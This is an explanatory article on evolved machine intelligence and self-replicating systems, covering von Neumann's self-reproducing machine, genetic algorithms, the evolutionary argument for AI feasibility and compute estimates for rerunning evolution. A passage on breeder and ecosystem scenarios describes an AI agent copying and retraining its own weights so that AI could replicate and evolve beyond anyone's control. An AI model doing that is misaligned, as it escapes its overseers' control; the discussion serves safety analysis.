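# Evolved machine intelligence and self-replicating artificial systems

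## Replication, variation and selection in machines

Evolved machine intelligence is intelligence that a machine acquires through repeated copying, variation and selection, without a designer working out in advance how the machine should think. Self-replicating artificial systems are machines or programs that bring about copies of themselves. The two subjects are related because evolution needs something that multiplies, and anything that multiplies with small inherited differences can begin to evolve. Engineers already breed designs and programs in this way, and biologists keep populations of self-copying programs to watch them evolve. AI safety researchers are concerned about whether AI systems could come to multiply and evolve without anyone controlling the process.

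A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, with or without help from its surroundings. The definition has to allow for help, because one that required complete self-sufficiency would exclude every known organism. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a virus relies on its host for all the machinery of replication, and that humans need a mate and certain amino acids from their food.

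### Where the idea came from

In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever. He wrote that the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, usefulness to people played the same role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals.

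Butler also recognised that the comparison was imperfect, because machines had no reproductive organs and depended on people "for even the continuance of their species". He thought people might eventually supply the organs, since doing so was in their interest. He finished by calling for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to judge how seriously he meant this. He reused the argument in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

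In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed developing machine intelligence by a process like evolution, with an experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might be able to program a machine to imitate an adult mind if they wasted nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and changes in it to mutations. He hoped this process would be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

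Turing's child machine did not make other machines. Butler could imagine no solution to that half of the problem, but by 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out in outline how a machine could build another like itself.

### The conditions for evolution

What a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection is surprisingly little. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

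1. Individuals in the population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in reproductive success, or fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance).

The population will change while all three conditions hold. These conditions don't require genes or cells. Lewontin stressed that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, so long as it makes offspring resemble their parents. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

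Lewontin's example at the lowest level contains no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the mutant molecules multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the original type would double 10 times in 41 minutes and the mutant 20.5 times, leaving the mutants ahead by more than a thousand to one. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so their ratio would not change. A variant therefore has a fitness only relative to an environment.

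Numbers on a strip of paper can also meet Lewontin's conditions. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, describes the experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked first by hand on graph paper and from 1953 on a computer at Princeton. In his simplest version, each square of a strip was empty or held a whole number, and at every step the number *n* copied itself into the square *n* places away. If two numbers collided in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The population adapted and then stabilized. Barricelli was disappointed that the numbers stayed plain numbers however many mutations occurred. When he changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the support of another number nearby, clusters of cooperating numbers appeared, along with parasites. Lewontin's conditions guarantee that a population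 changes, but not that it ever produces anything complicated, let alone intelligent.

A few theorists argue that evolution by natural selection does not require even reproduction. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated two types of unit that had no offspring. Periodic extinctions wiped out every unit, and only the changes the units had made to their surroundings carried over. These changes made the surroundings more likely to produce units of the same type, so the type that altered its surroundings more effectively could still become more common. The model has no mutation, so it shows how existing types can be sorted but not how new ones appear. Most biologists still treat reproduction as necessary.

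### One cycle of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies, varies and selects candidate solutions to a problem. TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm* uses a classroom example from Goldberg, in which the program searches for the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, which makes the algorithm easy to follow. Each candidate has a genome of five bits, which the program reads as a binary number, so 11000 is 16 + 8 = 24. The candidate's fitness is the square of that number. Coin tosses determine the first four genomes.

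| String | Number | Score | Share of total score | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1.23 | 1 |

The program selects strings by spinning a roulette wheel four times. Each string has a slot sized in proportion to its score, so a string with half of the total score fills about two of the four places on average. In this run, the best string received two copies and the worst received none.

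The program then pairs the survivors and swaps their tails, a step known as crossover. In TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm*, 01101 and 11000 exchange everything after the fourth bit and become 01100 and 11001. The other pair, 11000 and 10011, exchange everything after the second bit and become 11011 and 10000. The new numbers are 12, 25, 27 and 16, with scores of 144, 625, 729 and 256. In one generation the average score has risen from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best score from 576 to 729.

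The last step is mutation, in which the program goes through the strings bit by bit and occasionally flips one at random. To reach 11111, the population needs a 1 in the middle position, and after crossover only 01100 has one. That string also has the lowest score, so the roulette wheel will leave it out of the next generation about 71% of the time. Once it is gone, crossover can't restore the missing 1, but mutation can. If the middle bit of 11011 flips, the result is 11111, with the maximum score of 961. If the first bit flips instead, the result is 01011, which is 11, with a score of 121. The program flips bits without regard to their effect on the score, and the next round of scoring separates the good changes from the bad.

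The cycle then repeats from the scoring step. Current methods for breeding programs and AI models use the same loop, but their genomes are much longer and scoring takes more computation. Some use a language model to propose the changes.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The strings in that population are inert, and the program around them does all the copying. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1951) began with a logical obstacle to a machine copying itself. A machine that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of the product, as well as the equipment that reads the description and carries it out. It seems to follow that a machine can build only things simpler than itself. Yet organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods of evolution complexity has even increased.

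Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which elementary machine parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough, he thought. From such parts one could assemble three devices:

- *A*, a constructor. Given an instruction *I* that describes any machine, *A* builds that machine out of the floating parts.
- *B*, a copier. Given any instruction *I*, *B* makes a duplicate of it without carrying it out.
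- *C*, a controller. *C* first has *A* build the machine that *I* describes, then has *B* copy *I*, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

Let *D* be the three devices together, so that *D* = *A* + *B* + *C*. Inserting an instruction *I*<sub>D</sub> that describes *D* into *D* gives a machine *E* = *D* + *I*<sub>D</sub>. When *E* runs, *A* reads *I*<sub>D</sub> and builds a second *D*, *B* duplicates *I*<sub>D</sub>, and *C* joins the two to make another *E*, which floats away.

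The machine can replicate itself because it uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. If it could only follow instructions, the description would have to describe itself as well, since the offspring needs its own copy, and then describe that description, without end. A machine that could only copy would produce tapes but no new machine. With both operations the regress disappears, because *I*<sub>D</sub> has to describe only *D*, and *D* is complete before anyone writes *I*<sub>D</sub>.

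According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann required a self-reproducing machine that could undergo inheritable mutations. He set aside crystals, which repeat their own structure as they grow, as a trivial case. In his scheme, if an error enters the instruction, *A* builds an altered offspring and *B* passes the error on to the next generation. Most errors in the part that describes *D* are lethal because they damage the copying equipment. But the instruction can also describe an additional device *F*, which the machine builds along with its offspring. An error in that description changes *F* into *F′* and leaves reproduction intact, so descendants can accumulate new abilities while the copying machinery stays the same.

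Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can produce only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build something more complex. He did not specify that level.

The scheme shows that machine self-replication is logically possible, but little more. A detailed version, on a grid of cells in a simulated world, needed roughly 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape, far more than the computers of the 1950s could handle. Decades later, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) described an implementation with some simplifications. The design also ignores energy, and the machine cannot repair itself, so almost any outside disturbance could wreck it.

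### Selection and self-copying, apart and together

Selection can improve things that cannot copy themselves. Planners often use evolutionary algorithms to optimise bus timetables. The genome is a list of departure times, the score might be the total time that passengers spend waiting, and the program copies and alters the better timetables. Hintze uses this example to show that selection can improve a timetable without making it able to replicate. If the planner switches the program off, the copying stops, and even the best timetable cannot spread to another computer by itself.

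A neural network's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the network does, are stored in an ordinary file. An AI agent that copies its own weights file and starts up the copy has replicated. Hintze argues that it does not evolve, because a perfect copy introduces no variation. This is right, with two qualifications. First, selection could still act on a mixed population of different models that each copied themselves exactly, but only until the fastest copier had crowded out the rest. Second, if a person or the agent itself retrains a copy, and the altered weights go into the next copy, the differences are heritable and the lineage can evolve. Hintze lists a version of this route, in which a model copies its weights and trains the copy further on an inherited and varying body of text, but did not test it.

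Digital organisms, such as those in the artificial worlds Tierra and Avida, are programs that copy themselves inside a computer with occasional errors. Like bacteria, they replicate and vary, and variants that leave more working descendants become more common without anyone having to score them. Among self-copying things, fitness means the number of viable descendants, and nobody need have chosen what raises it. This is easily confused with fitness in a breeding program, which is a score that somebody chose and can rewrite.

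### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Whether people or circumstances decide what multiplies matters more for safety than whether evolution is happening. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as in dog breeding, the five-bit strings and Turing's succession of child machines. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open competition and no human controls reproduction, as with weeds and wild bacteria. Both terms come from a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper applies the terms to evolvable AI, its name for AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

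Each definition combines two questions, who selects and who controls reproduction, which can have different answers. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) sorts evolving robots into four types, according to whether humans assist with selection and whether they assist with reproduction. Present-day robots need help with reproduction because no 3D printer can make a good motor or a logic board, which somebody has to fit by hand. The environment could still determine which of those robots have descendants. Spiegelman's test-tube experiments were similarly mixed, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme and chose the chemical but did not score the molecules.

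A population can also move from one scenario to the other. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncontrolled evolution could follow if AI systems gained the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Both the ability to replicate and heritable variation are needed. An agent that made only exact copies of itself might spread beyond anyone's control and still not evolve, while a model that varied from one generation to the next only inside a company's breeding program would evolve under control. No one can yet measure where a given AI system stands between these cases. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) consider the distinction especially useful, but they object that regulators will find it hard to apply until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

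## The argument from the evolution of human intelligence

The human brain evolved through copying, variation and selection, without anyone setting a goal or measuring progress. Several philosophers and AI researchers have concluded from this that if an undirected process could produce intelligence, then people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, either by designing it or by running evolution on computers.

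The roboticist Hans Moravec was making the argument by 1976. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a passage in which he took "great confidence" from nature having produced intelligence several times. He compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Moravec also considered hardware very important. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that computers' capacity to handle information had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution.

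*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argues that there was no guarantee that then-current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power then available, which was a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. It also suggests that computers of the time might be powerful enough if they were programmed well enough.

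### The premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into explicit steps. In the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, settled on, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and nonmiraculously.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence in that way, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

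"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are events such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution needed no intelligence or foresight to get started, so humans, who have both, should in principle be much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. Both start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that, if it did, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for an evolutionary process. They differ in the next step.

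- **The argument from problem difficulty** adds that whatever is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, who may use any method they like, and that engineers will probably solve a problem of that kind before too long.
- **The argument from evolutionary algorithms** adds that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the selection that produced the human brain.

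It is easy to overlook how much the extra premise about engineers assumes. Anyone confident that engineers can match evolution needs evidence from somewhere other than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom observe that too much confidence would also make the argument pointless, since clever enough engineers could solve the problem however hard it was for evolution to solve. They also doubted the quantitative premise about fast computers, because a straightforward rerun of evolution would take far more computing power than they could foresee.

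### Possible and practical

The first premise alone shows that physical processes can produce human-level intelligence. Anyone who denies that a machine could ever have it must then say what the evolved brain has that no artificial system could have. Citing unusual physics in the brain would not be enough because, as Chalmers points out, people might build devices that use the same physics.

The argument does not show how soon anyone will build such a machine, or by what method. Moravec's comparison with flight illustrates this. Birds showed that flight was possible, but people built the first aeroplanes without breeding birds. Chalmers lists artificial evolution as one of several routes, alongside machine learning, writing the program directly and simulating a brain neuron by neuron, and says that his argument does not establish which will come first.

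Evolution's record is more useful as an upper limit on difficulty. *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides by Shulman, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution has enormous populations and any number of generations, but it explores only small changes to what already exists. People can search deliberately and use theories, though with less time and fewer resources. If deliberate search usually gives a large advantage, a problem that evolution solved should be well within people's reach. This is reassuring only if evolution had no more than moderate difficulty solving it, which both versions of the argument assume in their second premise.

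### What observers are bound to see

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers exist. LessWrong's entry *observation selection effect* explains selection effects in general with the example of a telephone poll. If only wealthy people own telephones, the poll will overestimate average wealth, even if everyone answers honestly.

Shulman compares the evolution of intelligence with that of biological sonar. An engineer who sees that bats have sonar can sensibly conclude that it isn't absurdly hard to evolve, because if it were, we should not expect to find it on our planet. The same reasoning fails for human intelligence, because any creature capable of asking how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer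 selection effects* adds that every intelligent species could look back on a long series of lucky accidents, from a well-placed planet to the first cells.

Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs for intelligence are so rare that it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. In either case, intelligent observers would find that evolution had produced them.

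Chalmers's word "nonmiraculously" does not avoid the problem. He notes that people who think evolution needed extraordinary luck will reject his first premise instead of his second. But the first premise now claims that humans evolved without extraordinary luck, not just that they evolved, and we can't infer how lucky we were from our own existence.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on how observers should reason from the fact that they are observers. Philosophers dispute this, and there are two leading rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the set of observers they count as relevantly like themselves. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour, other things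 being equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find that your room is one of the first ten.

Under self-sampling, heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms is therefore a hundred times more likely on heads, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

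Under self-indication, by contrast, tails is a hundred times more likely than heads before you look at your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds are even.

Suppose two hypotheses about evolution each have a prior probability of one half. The easy hypothesis is that intelligence arises on 1 suitable planet in 10, and the hard one is that it arises on 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there are a trillion suitable planets and that every civilisation has about the same number of members.

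| | Easy (1 in 10) | Hard (1 in a billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |
| Expected civilisations | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| Share of civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-indication | 99.999999% | 0.000001% |

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling favours neither hypothesis, because all such beings make the same observation under both. Self-indication multiplies each prior by the number of observers. The ratio of observers is 100 billion to 1,000, so self-indication favours the easy hypothesis by 100 million to one. Even someone who initially thought the hard hypothesis a million times more likely would end up favouring the easy one by a hundred to one.

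Under self-sampling, our existence favours neither hypothesis only if the universe is large. If there were only a million suitable planets, the hard hypothesis would probably predict no civilisations at all, and our existence would count heavily against it.

The 100 million to one ratio also needs a qualification. Under self-indication, we count only observers whose situation is indistinguishable from ours, and we see an old galaxy with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence were common and tended to spread between the stars, few observers would see such a galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom reply that self-indication would then favour explanations in which civilisations are common but invisible, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or because they destroy themselves first. They conclude that the rule still gives negligible probability to extreme difficulty, though intelligence could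 be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

Many people will find this too easy, because the rule gives near certainty about biology with hardly any biological evidence. It has other consequences that are just as hard to accept. For example, anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore spend the rest of their paper on what someone using only self-sampling can learn from the history of life.

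### Intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence guarantees that each development needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened twice. The selection effect therefore does not directly distort evidence from convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolving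 this sort of cognition from the first simple nervous systems was probably not exceedingly difficult.

They also list several ways the inference could fail. Octopus and crow brains might work on principles that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess but is useless for anything else. All these lineages share a planet, so unusually favourable geology would have helped them all. They also share an ancestor that already had neurons, which evolved only once. Less visible traits of that ancestor may have mattered too. For example, eyes appeared independently in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

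Convergence also doesn't extend to human-level intelligence, which has appeared only once. The last stretch might be very hard, or the first species to get there might take over the role of dominant tool user and leave no room for a second. In his slides, Shulman narrows the possibilities to three: human intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or our wormlike ancestor had an exceptionally lucky brain design that was easy to extend. The animal evidence can't show which of these is true, but it removes the reason to suspect a hard step along a large part of the evolutionary path.

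In a reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers agreed that the selection effect does not apply to the octopus evidence, and he was fairly sympathetic to self-indication. But he still thought the doubts were serious, so he gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and rested his case mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain.

### Hard steps

The other evidence comes from dates. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the similarity between the time intelligence took to evolve and the time available for it. (He used a longer estimate of the time available, about ten billion years.)

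Nobody knows how long intelligence takes to evolve on average. If it usually took far less time than a planet stays habitable, most intelligent species should live on young planets, but Earth is not young. It would be a coincidence if the two times were usually about the same, because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to how stars burn. That leaves the possibility that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. In that case it never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it often evolves late in the habitable period. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is rare.

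He attributed the rarity to a small number of hard steps, which are developments that are essential for intelligence but would take longer, on average, than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to picking locks by trial and error. In his example, a burglar has one hour to open five locks in sequence, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In one success, the two easiest locks took 0.005 and 0.09 hours, and the other three took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. The hard locks take about the same time in successful burglaries, however hard they are. Even a lock that took a million years on average would open in about a quarter of an hour.

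The mathematics behind this is simple. When every step is very unlikely and all of them nevertheless happen in time, their dates are spread like points thrown at random onto a line. With *n* points there are *n* + 1 gaps, which have the same average length. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of step number *m* as

*t*<sub>m</sub> = *m* × *t*<sub>h</sub> / (*n* + 1),

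where *t*<sub>h</sub> is the length of the habitable period. The last step should come at a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through. We appeared after 4.5 billion years out of perhaps 5.6 billion, or about 80% of the way, which is what four hard steps would lead us to expect.

The model also limits how many steps there can have been. The probability that a successful planet finishes all *n* steps within the first 80% of its habitable period is 0.8<sup>n</sup>. That is 21% for seven steps (the figure Hanson obtained), about 1% for twenty, and negligible for hundreds. So our ancestors may have been lucky at a few steps, but luck can't have sped up evolution at every stage.

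Recent hard steps are especially unlikely. If there were four hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4%. Shulman concludes that hard steps early in the history of life, such as the origin of multicellular bodies, matter little to AI, because engineers already have computers and don't need to evolve bodies.

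The dates, however, limit the number of hard steps but give almost no evidence of how hard each one was. A single step between apes and humans that succeeds on one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> fits the record as well as one that succeeds on one planet in a hundred. The late arrival of human intelligence also counts against the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. For these reasons, Shulman and Bostrom claim only "perhaps moderate support" for the second premise from self-sampling, compared with strong support from self-indication.

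### Were there any hard steps?

Carter could think of no reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was easy to evolve, but Earth scientists have suggested several. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there were no hard steps and that life had to wait for the planet to change. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*.

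The clearest example is the wait for oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need more than half of today's atmospheric oxygen. Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Intelligent animals that breathe as we do could not have appeared on the young Earth, however easy their brains were to evolve. On this account, humans appeared late in Earth's history because conditions did not suit them earlier.

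The candidates also look hard because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first lineage to make an innovation may occupy all the available space and shut out later ones. It may also destroy the conditions it arose in, as happened when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and made a second origin of life much less likely. Or other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving a trace. Photosynthetic bacteria, for instance, have become permanent parts of a complex cell at least twice. Biologists long knew of only one case, from more than a billion years ago, and believed it was the only one. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own from a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If these had lived and died out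 a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

For human intelligence, they point out that tool use, problem solving and social learning all occur in other animals, and that other human-like species may have existed until ours displaced them. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their case removes a reason for thinking that intelligence is hard to evolve, but does not show that it is easy. A step may have happened only once because competitors were shut out or because it took rare luck, and the two look the same today.

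Watson accepts that the planet's slow changes matter but still thinks there were hard steps. He considers oxygen-releasing photosynthesis a good candidate for one, because it evolved only once and every plant and alga acquired it from the same group of bacteria. He also allows for the delays after such innovations, about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air and more than a billion between the first complex cells and the spread of animals. His adapted model leaves two or three hard steps. In a rough calculation, subtracting 1.5 billion years for these delays from both the time we took to evolve and the time available gives 3.0 out of 4.1 billion, or 73%, which lies between the 67% expected for two steps and the 75% expected for three.

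Astronomers may be able to test these accounts by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. Watson predicts that they may find atmospheres like that of the early Earth but probably none like the later, oxygen-rich ones. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, explains that if there are no hard steps, astronomers should find the full range. However, the result would mostly concern photosynthesis and complex cells, both of which engineers can skip.

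The difficulty of the remaining steps greatly affects evolution-based estimates of how much computation human-level AI would require. Forecasters sometimes treat the computation that evolution performed on Earth as an upper limit, usually without correcting for the selection effect. If intelligence arises on one suitable planet in ten, a programmer who reran Earth's history would need about ten attempts on average to get it. If it arises on one in a billion, the programmer would need about a billion, unless the unlikely step came before the point where the simulation starts.

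## What it would cost to rerun evolution on computers

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on having computers fast enough to repeat the selection that produced the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the necessary computation in 2012, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did so again in 2020. Both estimates count only the work that nervous systems do and leave out cells, bodies and weather. They give the total computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

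### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. They reason that the expensive part of artificial evolution is testing each candidate, which means simulating its brain while it develops, learns and acts. Their calculation has four steps:

1. **Nervous systems alive at one time.** There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects in the world.
2. **Neurons in each.** A fruit fly has about 100,000. Many smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so giving every insect a fruit fly's brain is deliberately generous. The result is 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom raise to 10<sup>25</sup> to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons altogether.
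3. **Operations per neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and more detailed models take up to about 10<sup>10</sup>. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as one unit might manage with as little as 1 per neuron.
4. **Years of evolution.** They allow a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To finish in one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life did.

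Multiplying these figures gives a speed of 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP per second. (The paper has 10<sup>31</sup> at the lower end, a thousand times less than the product of its own factors.) A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the whole computation would take between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP.

Japan's K computer, the fastest supercomputer in 2011, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century of progress at that rate would multiply the K computer's speed by about 10<sup>15</sup>, which would still not be enough to rerun evolution.

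### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world economy. She used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, the computation performed by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

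Cotra assumes that our average ancestor since animals with neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago, was a tiny creature like a nematode worm. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup>, so she uses 10<sup>21</sup>. She assigns each worm 10,000 FLOP per second, a little more than one for each of its roughly 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Together the worms perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second. Over 600 million years, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, that comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Without rounding the seconds, the total would be 2 × 10<sup>41</sup>, a negligible difference here.

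| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at one time | 10<sup>19</sup> insects, plus a tenfold allowance for other animals | 10<sup>21</sup> worm-like creatures |
| Neurons in each | 100,000 | about 300 |
| Operations per second | 1 to 10<sup>10</sup> per neuron | 10,000 per animal |
| Duration | 1 billion years | 600 million years |
| Total | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |

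Cotra's total is close to the bottom of the other range because she counts fewer neurons and assumes only about 30 operations per second for each. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of operations per neuron. If the fine electrical detail inside a neuron matters to intelligence, the computation required could be billions of times greater, and nobody has shown how much of that detail a simulation could leave out.

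Cotra's probability distribution for the figure centres on 10<sup>41</sup>, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and leans towards lower values. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other and doubted that it was the most informative. But she thought it very likely that this much computation or less would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

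Her lowest anchor is based on a single human life. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 32 years uses about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total, which is 17 orders of magnitude less than evolution. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the lifetime figure assumes that learning is the main part of producing intelligence, while the evolution figure assumes that the main part is finding the brain's initial structure and learning rule.

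### The distance from present-day training runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Companies often don't publish these numbers, so somebody may already have done a larger run. Cotra's figure for evolution is about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times the figure for Grok 4.

The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace the gap would close in about 20 years. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a range of 18 to 24 years. If there has already been an unpublished run ten times the size of Grok 4's, the wait would be shorter by less than a year and a half. Reaching the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range at the same fivefold pace would take about 35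 years.

There are good reasons to doubt that the growth will continue for so long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs and expects that this source of growth could end around 2027. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so beyond some length it is better to wait and start a run later with better ones. If nothing replaced that third, growth would fall to about threefold a year and the gap would take about 31 years to close, though developers could compensate by using more chips. New models also don't always use more computation than the last. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, probably because scaling up further would have taken more time than the company felt it had.

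Money is a harder limit. If computing kept getting ten times cheaper every 6.7 years, it would be about a thousand times cheaper after 20 years. The remaining factor of 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> would have to come from spending. A budget of 100 million dollars for a run today would have to grow to 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> dollars, more than a hundred thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. The 20-year figure is therefore useful for picturing the size of the gap, but it is a poor forecast of when anyone will close it by brute force.

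### How much a generation can learn

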